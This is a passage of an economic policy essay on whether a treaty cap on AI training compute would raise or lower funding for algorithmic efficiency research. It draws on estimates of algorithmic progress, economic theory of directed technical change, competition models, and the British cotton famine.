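# Would a cap on AI training compute cut the funding of algorithmic research?

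## The cap and the two predictions about research funding

AI companies train a large model by running a learning procedure over vast amounts of text and other data on thousands of specialised chips, often for months. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as multiplications, and call the total the model's training compute. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference and needs far fewer chips. Over the past decade, the most dependable way to get a more capable model has been to use more training compute.

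A compute cap is a legal limit on the compute used to train one model. Researchers who fear that AI will become dangerous have proposed writing one into an international agreement, partly because inspectors can find a large cluster of chips more easily than software. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. That limit is slightly below the 3×10^24 FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

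A cap matters only if it binds, meaning that it is below the training compute companies would otherwise use. A company planning a run of 3×10^26 FLOP can ignore a limit of 10^27 FLOP until it plans a run above that limit. The limit also applies to each model separately, so a company may own any number of chips and use them for other things.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

The compute needed to reach a given ability falls every year, because researchers find better model designs, better data and better training recipes. The field calls this algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen models give a concrete case. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, took roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. (It also writes much longer answers, so some of the saving in training came back as a cost in inference.)

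*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes two ways of looking at gains in algorithmic efficiency: less compute for the same ability, or more ability for the same compute. Under a fixed cap of 10^25 FLOP, the gains take the second form, and the models that companies can legally train keep getting better. Researchers express this as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods are ten times as efficient as they were a year ago, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP now is as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP then.

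Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments have to lower the cap once companies can train a dangerous model with less compute than it allows. As the compute needed to train such a model keeps falling, clusters too small for anyone to monitor will eventually be enough. He thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough.

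To keep the ability of legal models constant, the cap must fall each year by the same factor by which efficiency rises, which we call the ratchet rate, g. After t years, the cap must equal the starting cap divided by g^t. If efficiency rises 3× a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP must fall to a ninth of that, about 1.1×10^24, in two years. At 10× a year, it must fall to a hundredth of its starting level in the same two years, and at 60×, to 1/3,600.

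Governments could try to slow the ratchet by restricting efficiency research, the paid work that produces algorithmic progress. Barnett expects that any halt lasting more than a few months would need some such restriction, and he admits that enforcement would be hard. Inspectors might have to track individual researchers and interview them regularly, and researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. It therefore matters a good deal how the cap alone would affect funding for efficiency research. If the cap reduces funding, the ratchet will slow without a ban. If it increases funding, governments will have to lower the cap faster than current trends suggest, and a ban would have to prevent more research.

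### How fast the ratchet has to turn

Barnett puts published estimates of algorithmic progress at 3× to 60× a year. The 3× comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 60× comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), in which Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the models that set successive records for reaching it with the least compute and drew a line through them. The median line implied that the compute needed fell 16-fold each year. A weighted average of the lines gave 57-fold, which he rounded up to 60.

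These lines are noisy. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the slopes for individual scores run from about 2× to about 30,000× a year. A critic suspected that two wasteful models had produced the result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average was 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable. Scher's overall guess is 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Anson Ho, surveying the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), estimates about 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

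The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher distinguishes catch-up from progress at the frontier. Catch-up is how quickly others match an existing model's ability with less compute. Progress at the frontier is how much algorithmic improvements advance the best models of the day, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because it requires estimating what an old method would have achieved with an amount of compute it was never tried with. Catch-up can be faster because smaller models can learn from the outputs of an existing strong model (distillation), and because competitors know the ability is achievable.

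A government should use the catch-up rate at first, since the abilities it worries about may already exist in models from before the cap. But catch-up depends on stronger models, and a binding cap stops companies from making new ones by adding training compute. Ho points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for a known ability but doesn't let anyone reach a higher ability with the same compute. The very fast catch-up rates should therefore slow as companies run out of abilities to distill from older models.

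Some gains also depend on scale. Ho cites experiments that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. Some apparent progress from new ideas may therefore come from a few old ideas whose gains increase as training runs grow, and a cap on the runs would end that increase. But the experiments were much smaller than real training runs, and the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude.

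Steven Byrnes, a writer on AI safety, puts progress lower than anyone in Barnett's range. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026) he estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and one correction to how researchers balanced model size against data, the core learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest to better data, distillation and hardware-specific tuning that must eventually reach a limit. He says he is no expert in training these models. His figure also leaves out gains from better data, which matter to a regulator. If better data lets a company train a dangerous model under the cap, the cap has to come down just as it would for a better algorithm.

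### Two chains from the cap to the laboratory

If governments agree on a cap and it binds everywhere, one prediction, the revenue effect, is that efficiency research shrinks. The questions in brackets mark the steps in the reasoning that need to be settled with evidence.

1. The cap stops companies from training any model with more than a set amount of compute.
2. New models come out weaker than they would have been.
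3. Companies and investors lower the revenue they expect from AI. (How much of that revenue depends on the next model, and how much on the ones already on sale?)
4. Investors put in less money. (Or do they welcome a rule that spares every company the cost of ever larger training runs?)
5. Companies cut pay and headcount in efficiency research. (Or do they cut chips and buildings, and keep the researchers?)
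6. Algorithmic progress slows. (By how much, for a given cut in spending?)

The opposite prediction, the scarcity effect, starts from the same cap.

1. The cap stops companies from training any model with more than a set amount of compute.
2. A company with money to spend can no longer turn it into a better model by paying for a bigger run.
3. Better methods become the main legal route to a better model, so each gain in efficiency is worth more. (Or does it pay better to build products around the models that exist?)
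4. Money, status and talented people move into efficiency research. (Was a lack of any of these holding it back before?)
5. Algorithmic progress speeds up. (Are there enough good ideas left to find?)

The revenue effect and the scarcity effect can operate at once, so showing that one exists doesn't establish which prediction is right. A company's spending on efficiency research is its development budget multiplied by the share of that budget that goes to such research. The revenue effect lowers the budget, and the scarcity effect raises the share. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on development and a tenth of that on efficiency research. If the cap halves its budget, the share has to double to a fifth to keep the research at $1 billion. The prediction of faster progress through company spending requires the share to rise by a larger factor than the budget falls, and the prediction of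 slower progress requires the reverse.

### Who has argued for them

People were arguing about this well before anyone drafted a treaty, mostly in blog posts and their comments, and mostly with a lot of hedging. The clearest early list of considerations comes from the discussion of Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*. Byrnes expects that large language models will never become the kind of AI that transforms the world, and that the dangerous kind will need new algorithms. For him, then, almost the only question about a pause is how it would affect algorithmic research. When a reader suggested that a pause would at least keep more powerful models from speeding up research, Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and listed others on both sides.

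He gave three reasons a pause might slow algorithmic progress: weaker AI research assistants, the chance that researchers learn only by doing very large runs, and the possibility that a pause "reduces AI profit which would otherwise be reinvested in R&D". The last is the revenue effect, which he qualified with "maybe". He also suggested that a pause might speed progress, because giant runs may distract from algorithmic work. His other argument for faster progress, which neither chain above includes, is that a pause makes it cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so a wider range of companies and researchers can get there and compete on algorithms because they can't compete on size. If he is right, efficiency research could grow even while the big companies' budgets shrink.

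Byrnes thought a pause would "probably lead to more algorithmic progress", though he didn't have great confidence in this. A reader doubted that a pause would draw in much more effort than companies were already making. In June 2026 Byrnes added a note to his post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau".

Nora Belrose takes the same side of the policy debate for different reasons. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), she worries chiefly that a pause would hamper safety research and that progress would jump when it ended, because hardware would have improved in the meantime. If the price-performance of chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, a company would get 16 times as much computing for its money after a ten-year pause. She also expects legal laboratories to build models that "have fewer parameters than GPT-4, but use them more efficiently",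 which is a form of the scarcity effect. But she assumes that only some countries join the pause, and that money moves abroad as governments outside it try to attract AI investment. A cap that binds everywhere would prevent that move, so her essay supports the scarcity chain less than its title might suggest.

Zach Stein-Perlman came closest to setting out the revenue chain in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a post about whether companies would quickly catch up once a limit on training compute ended. He put the answer somewhere between a full catch-up and none, and said he didn't know where, but he thought a full catch-up less realistic because AI progress leads to more progress. Revenue from AI allows and encourages more spending, the promise of better AI attracts investment, and a company making progress finds it easier to hire and keep researchers. He doesn't claim that a cap would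 cut algorithmic research in particular, though that is a natural inference from his argument.

He was much blunter about the scarcity effect. The idea that companies unable to scale up would focus on algorithms "sounds very false" to him. In a footnote he considers three ways it could happen. Staff might switch from scaling to algorithms, which he finds "kind of plausible", but he doubts that research labour is that interchangeable. Money might switch too, but he thinks laboratories "aren't funding-constrained that way". Finally, laboratories might have been making less algorithmic progress than they easily could have, in which case he wants to know why.

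If money doesn't limit algorithmic research, both predictions are doubtful. Money freed by the cap won't speed up the research, and lost revenue won't slow it much unless the loss is large enough to affect researchers' salaries.

The same post appeared on an online forum, where a commenter made a better version of the scarcity argument. The commenter said that laboratories already work on efficiency, but that researchers will find different things under a fixed limit, because they might try something drastic instead of the small, safe improvements they look for when they have twice last year's compute. The commenter cited techniques that laboratories seemed to be neglecting, such as RWKV, an alternative to the Transformer. Stein-Perlman replied that he'd be surprised if fundamentally better methods could be found and laboratories weren't already looking for them, though he was pretty unconfident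 and said that people inside the big laboratories could change his mind. The commenter conceded that researchers can't change direction immediately, so a cap would probably still delay progress by a moderate amount of time.

Ho makes a related argument in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that explains why the neglect might be rational. When a training run is enormous, a risky new method that fails wastes an enormous sum, so the richest companies tend to stick to methods they trust. Companies with less compute have more reason to take risks. Ho still doubts that poorer companies innovate faster, because richer ones can afford more experiments and better-paid researchers. But he is comparing rich companies with poor ones, whereas a cap would shrink only a rich company's largest runs and leave its experiments and research staff in place. Trying a new method would then be cheaper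 for the companies best placed to do it. I think this supports the scarcity effect, if research funding holds up.

### Effects that don't pass through funding

A cap could slow algorithmic progress even if every research budget stayed the same, because testing new methods takes chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) makes this point, although its analysis suggests that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Under a cap, nobody could legally run the large-scale test or train at that scale, so it would not matter if a method failed there.

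The effect of a cap depends heavily on what it covers. A limit on the compute used to train each model leaves the rest of a company's chips alone, and may even free some for experiments that would otherwise have gone into one giant run. A limit on all the compute a company uses for research would restrict experiments directly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, recommends a hard cap on total research and development compute, with a progressive tax below it. If algorithmic progress slowed under such a cap, the slowdown would be very weak evidence about funding, because the cap would also have restricted experiments.

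AI research assistants are the other direct channel. In 2023 Byrnes considered them useful but no more important than ordinary programming tools, which helped tip him towards expecting faster progress under a pause. That judgement now looks dated. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and on about 8% a year later, which Epoch reads as a sign of help from AI. A cap wouldn't take away existing assistants, but it would hold back their successors, so researchers would work more slowly than they otherwise might, whatever their employers paid them.

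## Economic theory: when scarcity raises research spending and when lost revenue cuts it

Economists have argued since the 1930s about what happens to invention when an input becomes scarce. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), John Hicks called a change in relative prices "a spur to invention" and expected inventors to economise on whatever had become expensive. The scarcity effect is this argument applied to compute instead of labour. Hicks also noticed that some of these inventions would have been profitable at the old prices, if anyone had known about them. Stein-Perlman questioned whether AI laboratories had overlooked any such methods.

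Economic historians took up the idea. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that expensive labour made American manufacturers mechanise faster than British ones in the 19th century. Robert Allen later gave a similar explanation for the spinning jenny, which spread quickly in Britain and slowly in France and India, where the labour it saved was cheap.

*Directed Technical Change* (2002), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, distinguishes two incentives for inventors. The price effect draws them towards scarce inputs, because saving an expensive input is worth more. The market size effect draws them towards abundant inputs, because an invention earns more when there is more of the input to use it on. Under a compute cap, each FLOP that a more efficient method saves is worth more than before, but the method applies to fewer FLOP.

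That paper is about the direction of research. A later paper, Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), is about the amount. Acemoglu proved that scarce labour encourages technological advance if better technology lowers the value of an extra worker, and discourages it if better technology raises that value. He treats the second case as the normal one. In the growth models that economists use most, better technology makes workers more valuable, so a shortage of workers slows invention. He adds that the mathematics is not specific to labour, so the result also applies to compute.

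### The condition on revenue

Suppose a company has algorithms of quality A and is allowed to use compute K in its largest training run. Its effective compute is x = AK, and it earns V(x), which rises with x.

1. Hold K fixed and improve the algorithms slightly. Each unit of A adds K units of effective compute, and each of those units brings in V'(x), the slope of the revenue curve. The gain from better algorithms is therefore K·V'(AK).
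2. Now cut K. The K at the front shrinks, which is the market size effect. But V'(AK) grows if effective compute has diminishing returns, since the company has less of it and values an extra unit more. This is the price effect.
3. To see which change is larger, differentiate the gain with respect to K. The result is V'(x) + xV''(x). If it is negative, a cut in K raises the gain from better algorithms, and this happens when −xV''(x)/V'(x) is above 1.

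The last expression, the curvature of the revenue curve, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of effective compute falls when the company has 1% more effective compute. That value has to fall by more than 1% for the scarcity effect to outweigh the effect of lost revenue, so diminishing returns alone are not enough.

An equivalent definition is easier to check against a company's sales. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds fewer dollars of revenue than the one before if curvature is above 1, the same amount if it is exactly 1, and more if it is below 1.

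### Two revenue curves and a tenfold cut

To put numbers on the condition, let algorithm quality be A = L^0.5, where L is research labour, so that quadrupling the researchers doubles the quality. The company hires researchers at a fixed wage w until the last one adds revenue equal to w.

Suppose first that revenue keeps climbing with effective compute, so that V = B·x^0.5, with B constant. The curvature is then 0.5, and a tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies revenue by about 3.2. Substituting x = L^0.5·K gives V = B·L^0.25·K^0.5. The company hires researchers until the revenue added by one more equals the wage, 0.25·B·L^(−0.75)·K^0.5 = w, so L is proportional to K^(2/3). If the cap cuts K tenfold, the number of researchers falls by a factor of about 4.6.

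Suppose instead that revenue approaches a ceiling, so that V = Vmax − c/x, where c is another constant. Customers already have most of what they want from AI, and each tenfold increase in effective compute closes nine tenths of the remaining gap between V and Vmax. The curvature is 2. The company hires until 0.5·c·L^(−1.5)/K = w, so L is proportional to K^(−2/3). The same tenfold cut in K now leads the company to employ about 4.6 times as many researchers.

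If the curve has constant curvature R and the link between researchers and algorithms is the same as before, L is proportional to K^(2(1−R)/(1+R)). The table shows the result for a tenfold cut in K.

| Curvature of revenue | Research labour | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 4.6 times | falls 21.5 times |
| 0.9 | falls by 22% | falls 11.3 times |
| 1 | unchanged | falls 10 times |
| 1.1 | rises by 25% | falls 9.0 times |
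| 2 | rises 4.6 times | falls 4.6 times |

Effective compute falls in every row. Even with strong saturation, the extra researchers recover only part of the loss, because hiring them costs money and each adds less than the one before. Near a curvature of 1, the cap hardly changes research, so a small error in measuring the curve can reverse the predicted direction of the change but makes little practical difference.

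These results depend heavily on the fixed wage. If few people can do this research and they have no better options elsewhere, headcount will barely change and pay will adjust instead. With headcount held constant, a tenfold cut in K lowers the pay that companies will offer by a factor of 3.2 on the first curve and raises it tenfold on the second, while algorithmic progress doesn't change in either case. Lower AI revenue could therefore cut salaries substantially before it reduced research much, at least until some researchers left for other industries.

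### When compute works with other inputs

The formula V(AK) treats the company as though it had nothing but algorithms and compute. Acemoglu works out the condition for a business that combines the scarce input with others, which for an AI company might be engineers, data and office software. Better technology multiplies the scarce input, as A multiplies K. What matters then is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the other inputs can stand in for the scarce one. If doubling every input doubles the output, scarcity encourages invention only when

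(earnings of the scarce input) / (earnings of the other inputs) < (1 − σ)/σ.

If σ is 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and scarcity always discourages invention. If σ is 0.5, scarcity encourages invention only when compute earns less than all the other inputs together. If compute earns twice as much as the rest, σ has to be below one third. A low σ makes it easier for scarcity to encourage invention because the other inputs soon limit output. A company with few good engineers and little data soon has all the effective compute they can use, and further efficiency gains make extra chips less valuable. The condition is also easier to meet if doubling all the inputs less than doubles output.

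Theory gives more support to Hicks when a technology replaces an input instead of making it more productive. In models where machines take over workers' tasks, Acemoglu finds that scarce labour tends to encourage the development of those machines, and in one version it always does. An AI company could similarly replace some training compute by paying experts to write better training examples, or by letting a finished model spend longer on each answer. The second option uses inference compute, which a training cap doesn't limit. Research on such substitutes could grow under a cap even if the curvature of revenue is below 1.

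Another assumption in V(AK) is that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models what happens when AI automates AI research, rejects this assumption because most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. In its alternative model, better algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. Past that point, more research of the same kind adds nothing until compute grows. A company at the cap would then have no reason to fund such research, however much its customers would pay for a better model. Its researchers would have to look for methods that work well at small scale. The paper predicts that rapid progress with limited compute would require redirecting research in this way, for which it uses Acemoglu's term "directed technical change".

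The formula also omits experiments, since A depends only on researchers. As a result, it probably underestimates research under a cap on each training run and overestimates it under a cap on all research compute.

### Which curve AI revenue resembles

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, why a company that expects enormous gains from AI wouldn't put far more than half its compute into training. Amodei answered that research compute has "log returns to scale". In his stylised example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, and raising training's share from 50% to 70% costs another $20 billion for only 1.4 times as much training compute. He thought the company might do better to spend the money on inference or on hiring better engineers.

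If revenue followed the logarithm of effective compute, the curvature would be 1 and a cap would not change research spending. But Amodei was describing returns on research compute, and customers need not pay in proportion to how good a model is. If each step in ability opens up more valuable work than the last, revenue grows faster than the logarithm and the curvature falls below 1.

His own forecast follows that pattern. He expected AI revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and in the trillions before 2030, while the industry's compute grows about threefold a year. Each threefold increase in compute would come with far more new revenue than the one before. But he attributes part of the later jump to the time customers need to adopt AI, and a cap on training wouldn't stop them from adopting models that already exist.

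Prices also suggest a curvature below 1. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied the market in which businesses pay to send requests to AI models, using data from the marketplace OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. They compared the prices of 152 models with their scores on an index of eight benchmarks. Each additional point on the index was associated with a price about 3.9% higher, so prices rose exponentially with the score. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds a roughly constant number of points, price behaves like the curve V = B·x^b with b above zero, whose curvature is below 1.

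Revenue also depends on quantity, though, and most customers don't buy the best models. In December 2025, when the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, the median unit of text that OpenRouter processed came from a model scoring about 0.44, and 90% came from models scoring below about 0.6. Programmers used models close to the best available, while people who wanted translation or role-play used much weaker ones. So the curve probably differs between customers. A company that sells mostly to programmers loses more from a cap than one that sells translation, and its research budget is more likely to shrink.

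The same researchers estimated that when a provider charged 1% less for a model, use of that provider's version rose by slightly more than 1%. If ε is this percentage rise, a company that sells x units of AI service earns revenue proportional to x^(1−1/ε), which has a curvature of 1/ε. An ε of 1.1 gives a curvature of 0.91, and a tenfold cut in compute in the example above would then reduce research labour by about 20%.

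I would not rely heavily on that figure. The estimate covers the short run, and businesses may find many more uses for cheap AI over several years, which would raise ε and lower the curvature. But some of the response comes from customers switching between providers of the same model, so total demand probably responds less than the estimate implies. Customers may also respond differently to a better model than to a cheaper one.

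Caoui (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, estimated consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay, using comparisons in which people chose between two models' answers. Surplus per user rose by 38% to 54% between 2024 and 2025. Smarter models accounted for 61% of the average user's gain, or a rise of roughly 23% to 33%. If effective compute rose about tenfold in that year, which is Ho's estimate for algorithmic progress alone, and if value follows a curve of the form B·x^b, then b is about 0.1 and the curvature about 0.9. A larger rise in effective compute would put the curvature closer to 1. One year of data is enough to estimate the curve's slope but not how the slope changes, so the form of the curve is an assumption here. The calculation also concerns value to users, and companies capture only part of that.

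These estimates are close to 1, and most are slightly below it. They seem to suggest a modest revenue effect for a single company, but there is a real chance that the effect goes in the opposite direction.

### Companies competing for the same customers

The analysis so far assumes that the company has no rivals, which leaves out one of the main reasons to do research. Much of what an AI company earns depends on being better than its rivals. On OpenRouter, the leading model typically kept its place for only a few months, and none of the ten most-used models in December 2025 existed ten months earlier.

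Suppose n companies compete for customers who spend a fixed total P, the prize. Each company's share of the prize equals its share of the companies' combined effective compute:

share of company i = A_i·K_i / (A_1·K_1 + … + A_n·K_n).

If the cap gives everyone the same K, it appears in every term and cancels. Shares then depend only on algorithms, whether the cap is 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. With A = L^0.5 as before, a company with share s gains P·s(1−s)/(2L) from one more unit of research labour. It hires until that equals the wage, so it spends P·s(1−s)/2 on research. If all n companies are alike, each has a share of 1/n and spends

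P·(n−1)/(2n²).

In this model, each of three companies competing for a $100 billion market spends $11.1 billion on research, for a total of $33.3 billion. Lowering every company's cap tenfold leaves that spending unchanged, while halving the market halves it, to $5.6 billion each. Research spending therefore still falls in proportion to lost revenue, but only through the size of the market, and the absolute quality of any one company's models no longer matters.

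By the same arithmetic, without a cap each of the three companies spends $22.2 billion on compute, which together with research uses up all of the $33.3 billion it earns. A cap that halved the compute bill would leave each company with $11.1 billion of profit and no change in its research or its share of customers. Acemoglu makes the related point that an environmental regulation can't raise the profit of a single company that was already maximising it, but regulating a whole industry can make every company in it more profitable. In this model, a compute cap raises profits by stopping the companies from trying to outspend each other on chips.

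Companies don't start out equal, however. In a hypothetical market with two competitors, one has four times the other's compute. Each spends $8 billion on research, and the larger one takes 80% of the market. If a cap brings both to the same level of compute, each spends $12.5 billion, because the leader can no longer rely on its compute advantage and the follower has a real chance of catching up. This somewhat supports Byrnes's expectation that a pause would strengthen competition over algorithms.

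Byrnes also expected newcomers, and in the model they raise total research spending. With five equal companies instead of three, the total rises from $33.3 billion to $40 billion. It can't exceed $50 billion, half of the prize, however many companies enter, so new entrants could offset a fall in the prize of at most a third. Each of the five companies spends only $8 billion, so its algorithms are about 15% worse than with three companies. The best algorithm is therefore worse even though total spending is higher, unless companies copy each other's methods or discover different things.

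Amodei expects AI to settle at three or four large companies, as cloud computing has, because entering takes so much money and expertise. A cap could bring in newcomers by reducing the money needed for training, though they would still have to pay for chips to serve their customers. The obvious candidates are the open-source companies that already give their models away. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 organisations with models on OpenRouter in January 2025 and 85 by December, and most of the newcomers specialised in open-source models. Those models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Entrants like these would increase n but also reduce P, because customers who switch to them pay much less.

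Patel argued to Amodei that if compute stays capped, a laboratory can charge only for being better than the alternatives, so it has to keep making algorithmic progress to earn a margin. Amodei disagreed, pointing to cloud companies that sell very similar products and still make money. If Patel is right, a cap gives companies a strong reason to keep paying for research. But if no company could stay ahead for long, research would earn them less, because competition would shift most of the value to customers.

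The weakest part of this model is its assumption that the prize, P, is fixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that some new models mainly took users from competitors while others mainly brought in new ones. In the later data from Demirer and colleagues, Anthropic's new Sonnet models drew demand mostly from older Sonnet models, whereas Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 at first grew without taking much from other models. Releases that bring in new customers enlarge P, so a cap that prevented them would leave P smaller than it would otherwise have become. The model also leaves out companies that fail. If the prize halves, the three companies spend $16.7 billion on research between them if they all stay, but only $12.5 billion if one goes bankrupt.

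### Companies with limited funds

Both models above assume that a company can pay for any research that is worth its cost. Many AI companies depend on outside investors and can't raise unlimited amounts, so some worthwhile research may go unfunded. In that case, a cap would help fund this research by freeing money that would have gone to training compute.

Let f be the share of the research and development budget that the cap frees, because the company can no longer spend it on large training runs. Let d be the share by which the whole budget shrinks when investors and customers pay less. Before the cap, everything other than those runs received 1 − f of the budget. Afterwards it can receive 1 − d. The ratio is

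(1 − d)/(1 − f),

and funds for the rest rise only if d is below f.

If a company has a budget of $10 billion and f is 30%, $7 billion goes to salaries, experiments, data and everything else. If the budget then falls by 20%, $8 billion is left for those things, a rise of 14%. If it falls by 50%, $5 billion is left, a drop of 29%. A 30% budget cut leaves this spending unchanged. Companies with a larger f can lose a larger share of their budget before this spending falls. The size of f depends on the company's accounts and on how low the cap is, since a legal training run still costs something.

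A modest loss of revenue can cause a large cut in the budget. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip industry analyst Dylan Patel said that running a megawatt of AI chips costs about $10 million to $15 million, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At a cost of $13 million, that leaves $37 million the company can spend on training. If revenue per megawatt fell by 20%, to $40 million, $27 million would be left, a fall of 27%. A revenue loss of about 22% would cut the money left for training by 30%, the break-even point. A less profitable company is more exposed. If it earned $25 million per megawatt, the same 20% fall in revenue would cut what it had left for training from $12 million to $7 million, or by 42%. Investors could reduce the cut by lending, or make it worse by withdrawing.

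In the first year or so after a cap, researchers might have more compute for experiments than before, even as their company lost money. Companies buy compute long before they know how much customers will want, and Amodei told Patel that when demand turns out lower than expected, research gets the spare chips. The danger comes later, when the company has to pay for the compute. Amodei also said that a company that bought compute on a trillion-dollar scale would go bankrupt if the revenue came a year late, and the break-even rule does not account for bankruptcy.

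The rule also doesn't determine what the money buys. The freed 14% could go to efficiency research, inference (as in Amodei's example), product development or shareholders. If every laboratory tried to hire the same few hundred people, most of the money would go to higher pay. Similarly, a 29% cut could lower salaries without shrinking the research group.

### How long companies expect the cap to last

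The cap is permanent in all three models, but researchers work today on methods that companies will use for years. If companies expect the cap to end in eighteen months, a method that works best in very large runs keeps most of its value, and investors have a reason to keep funding it. A short cap would therefore raise or cut research spending by less than the models predict. If companies expect the cap to last, research on large-scale methods loses its purpose, and spending changes by the full amount predicted.

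If the cap falls at the ratchet rate, however, effective compute AK stays constant, and so does V(AK). The industry as a whole earns nothing extra from better algorithms, so a company without rivals would have no reason to fund efficiency research, whatever the curvature of its revenue.

A company with rivals would still fund algorithmic research if the government lowered the cap as methods improved. If the cap depends on what the whole industry can do, a company that finds a better method and keeps it secret can outperform the others until they catch up. In the rivalry model, K cancels at every level of the cap, so each company spends as much on research as it did before. The ratchet does remove the part of the reward that came from enlarging the market, and with it the reason to publish. Companies would have more cause to hide their gains from one another and from the government.

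## Studies of other industries that lost an input or a market

In theory, the effect of a cap depends on the curvature of AI revenue, and the available estimates put that curvature close to the value at which a cap has no effect. Other industries provide more direct evidence. Economists have measured how research changed when cotton mills lost their raw material, appliance makers faced higher energy prices, drug companies gained and lost customers, and governments legally limited pollution and stem-cell research.

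An industry that does more research on one subject may be doing more research in total, or it may have moved people from other work. The comparison with a training cap also depends on how quickly research responded and whether customers still wanted the final product, because a cap would make AI products weaker.

Most of the studies measure research by counting patents. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, argues that patents sorted by application date closely follow research activity. He concedes that most patents have little commercial value and that some inventors prefer secrecy. Economists usually report how research responds as an elasticity, the percentage change in research that goes with a 1% change in a price or sales.

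### Cotton mills without American cotton

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. The United States had supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton in 1860, and India, the only other large source, 17%. British cotton mills' output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of workers lost their jobs or worked short time. In *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (2014, published in *Econometrica* in 2015), Hanlon studied how British inventors responded.

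Indian cotton was a poor replacement for American cotton. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, the saw gins designed for American cotton cut the fibres short, and middlemen added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. Mills that wanted to use it needed better gins to remove the seeds, better openers and scutchers to loosen and clean the compressed fibre, and better carding machines to remove dirt.

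Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and compared those three types of machine with 19 other types used in preparing and spinning cotton. Relative to the others, patents on the three types roughly tripled during the war. Their share of the patents in these categories rose from 4% to 6% before the war to more than 15% at the peak in 1863, then fell back to 6% by 1867.

With only three affected categories, the result could be a coincidence. To check, Hanlon reran the comparison for all 1,540 possible sets of three among the 22 categories, and almost none showed as large an increase. The result also narrowly passed a much more conservative test. Patents that inventors later paid to renew, which were probably more valuable, also increased, but under the conservative test that increase could have been due to chance.

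The increase doesn't seem to have come at the expense of other research on these machines. If patents in the other 19 categories had stayed level, a rise from 5% to 15% of the total would mean about 12% more patents overall. Hanlon found no rise in weaving and finishing patents, or in patents outside textiles. So the direction of research changed much more than the total number of patents, which grew a little.

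The response was also fast. Patents on carding machines rose first, because inventors could improve the machines by changing a part. Patents on gins, which often needed an entirely new design, peaked in 1863 and 1864. Dobson & Barlow, a machine maker in Bolton with 1,600 workers, had no record of making gins before the war but went through four gin designs in four years. It also received 53 orders to alter a total of at least 1,085 existing carding machines.

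This case appears to support the scarcity effect, because inventors worked harder after the industry lost its main input and half its output. But two features make it a weaker guide to AI.

Mills lost output, while machine makers such as Dobson & Barlow did much of the inventing. A machine maker could sell new equipment to a mill that was short of American cotton, even if the mill was doing badly. AI companies do most of their efficiency research themselves, so a fall in their revenue would directly affect their research budgets.

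The inventors also did little to reduce waste of American cotton. Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862 and 15.5% to 17.9% by 1866–68, a drop of 19% to 30%. Waste from other cotton stayed at about 10%. Inventors worked on the input that mills could still buy, which is the market size effect from Acemoglu's theory. If AI companies behaved the same way, they would invest in inputs the cap didn't restrict, such as better training data, which would still weaken the cap.

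Demand for cloth seems to have held up during the shortage, since mills paid sharply higher prices for every variety of cotton until 1865. Many people in Britain also expected the shortage to outlast the war, because they doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. If inventors had expected normal supplies within a year, they would have had much less reason to design a new gin. Likewise, laboratories that expect a short pause in training would have much less reason to fund algorithmic research.

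### Dearer energy

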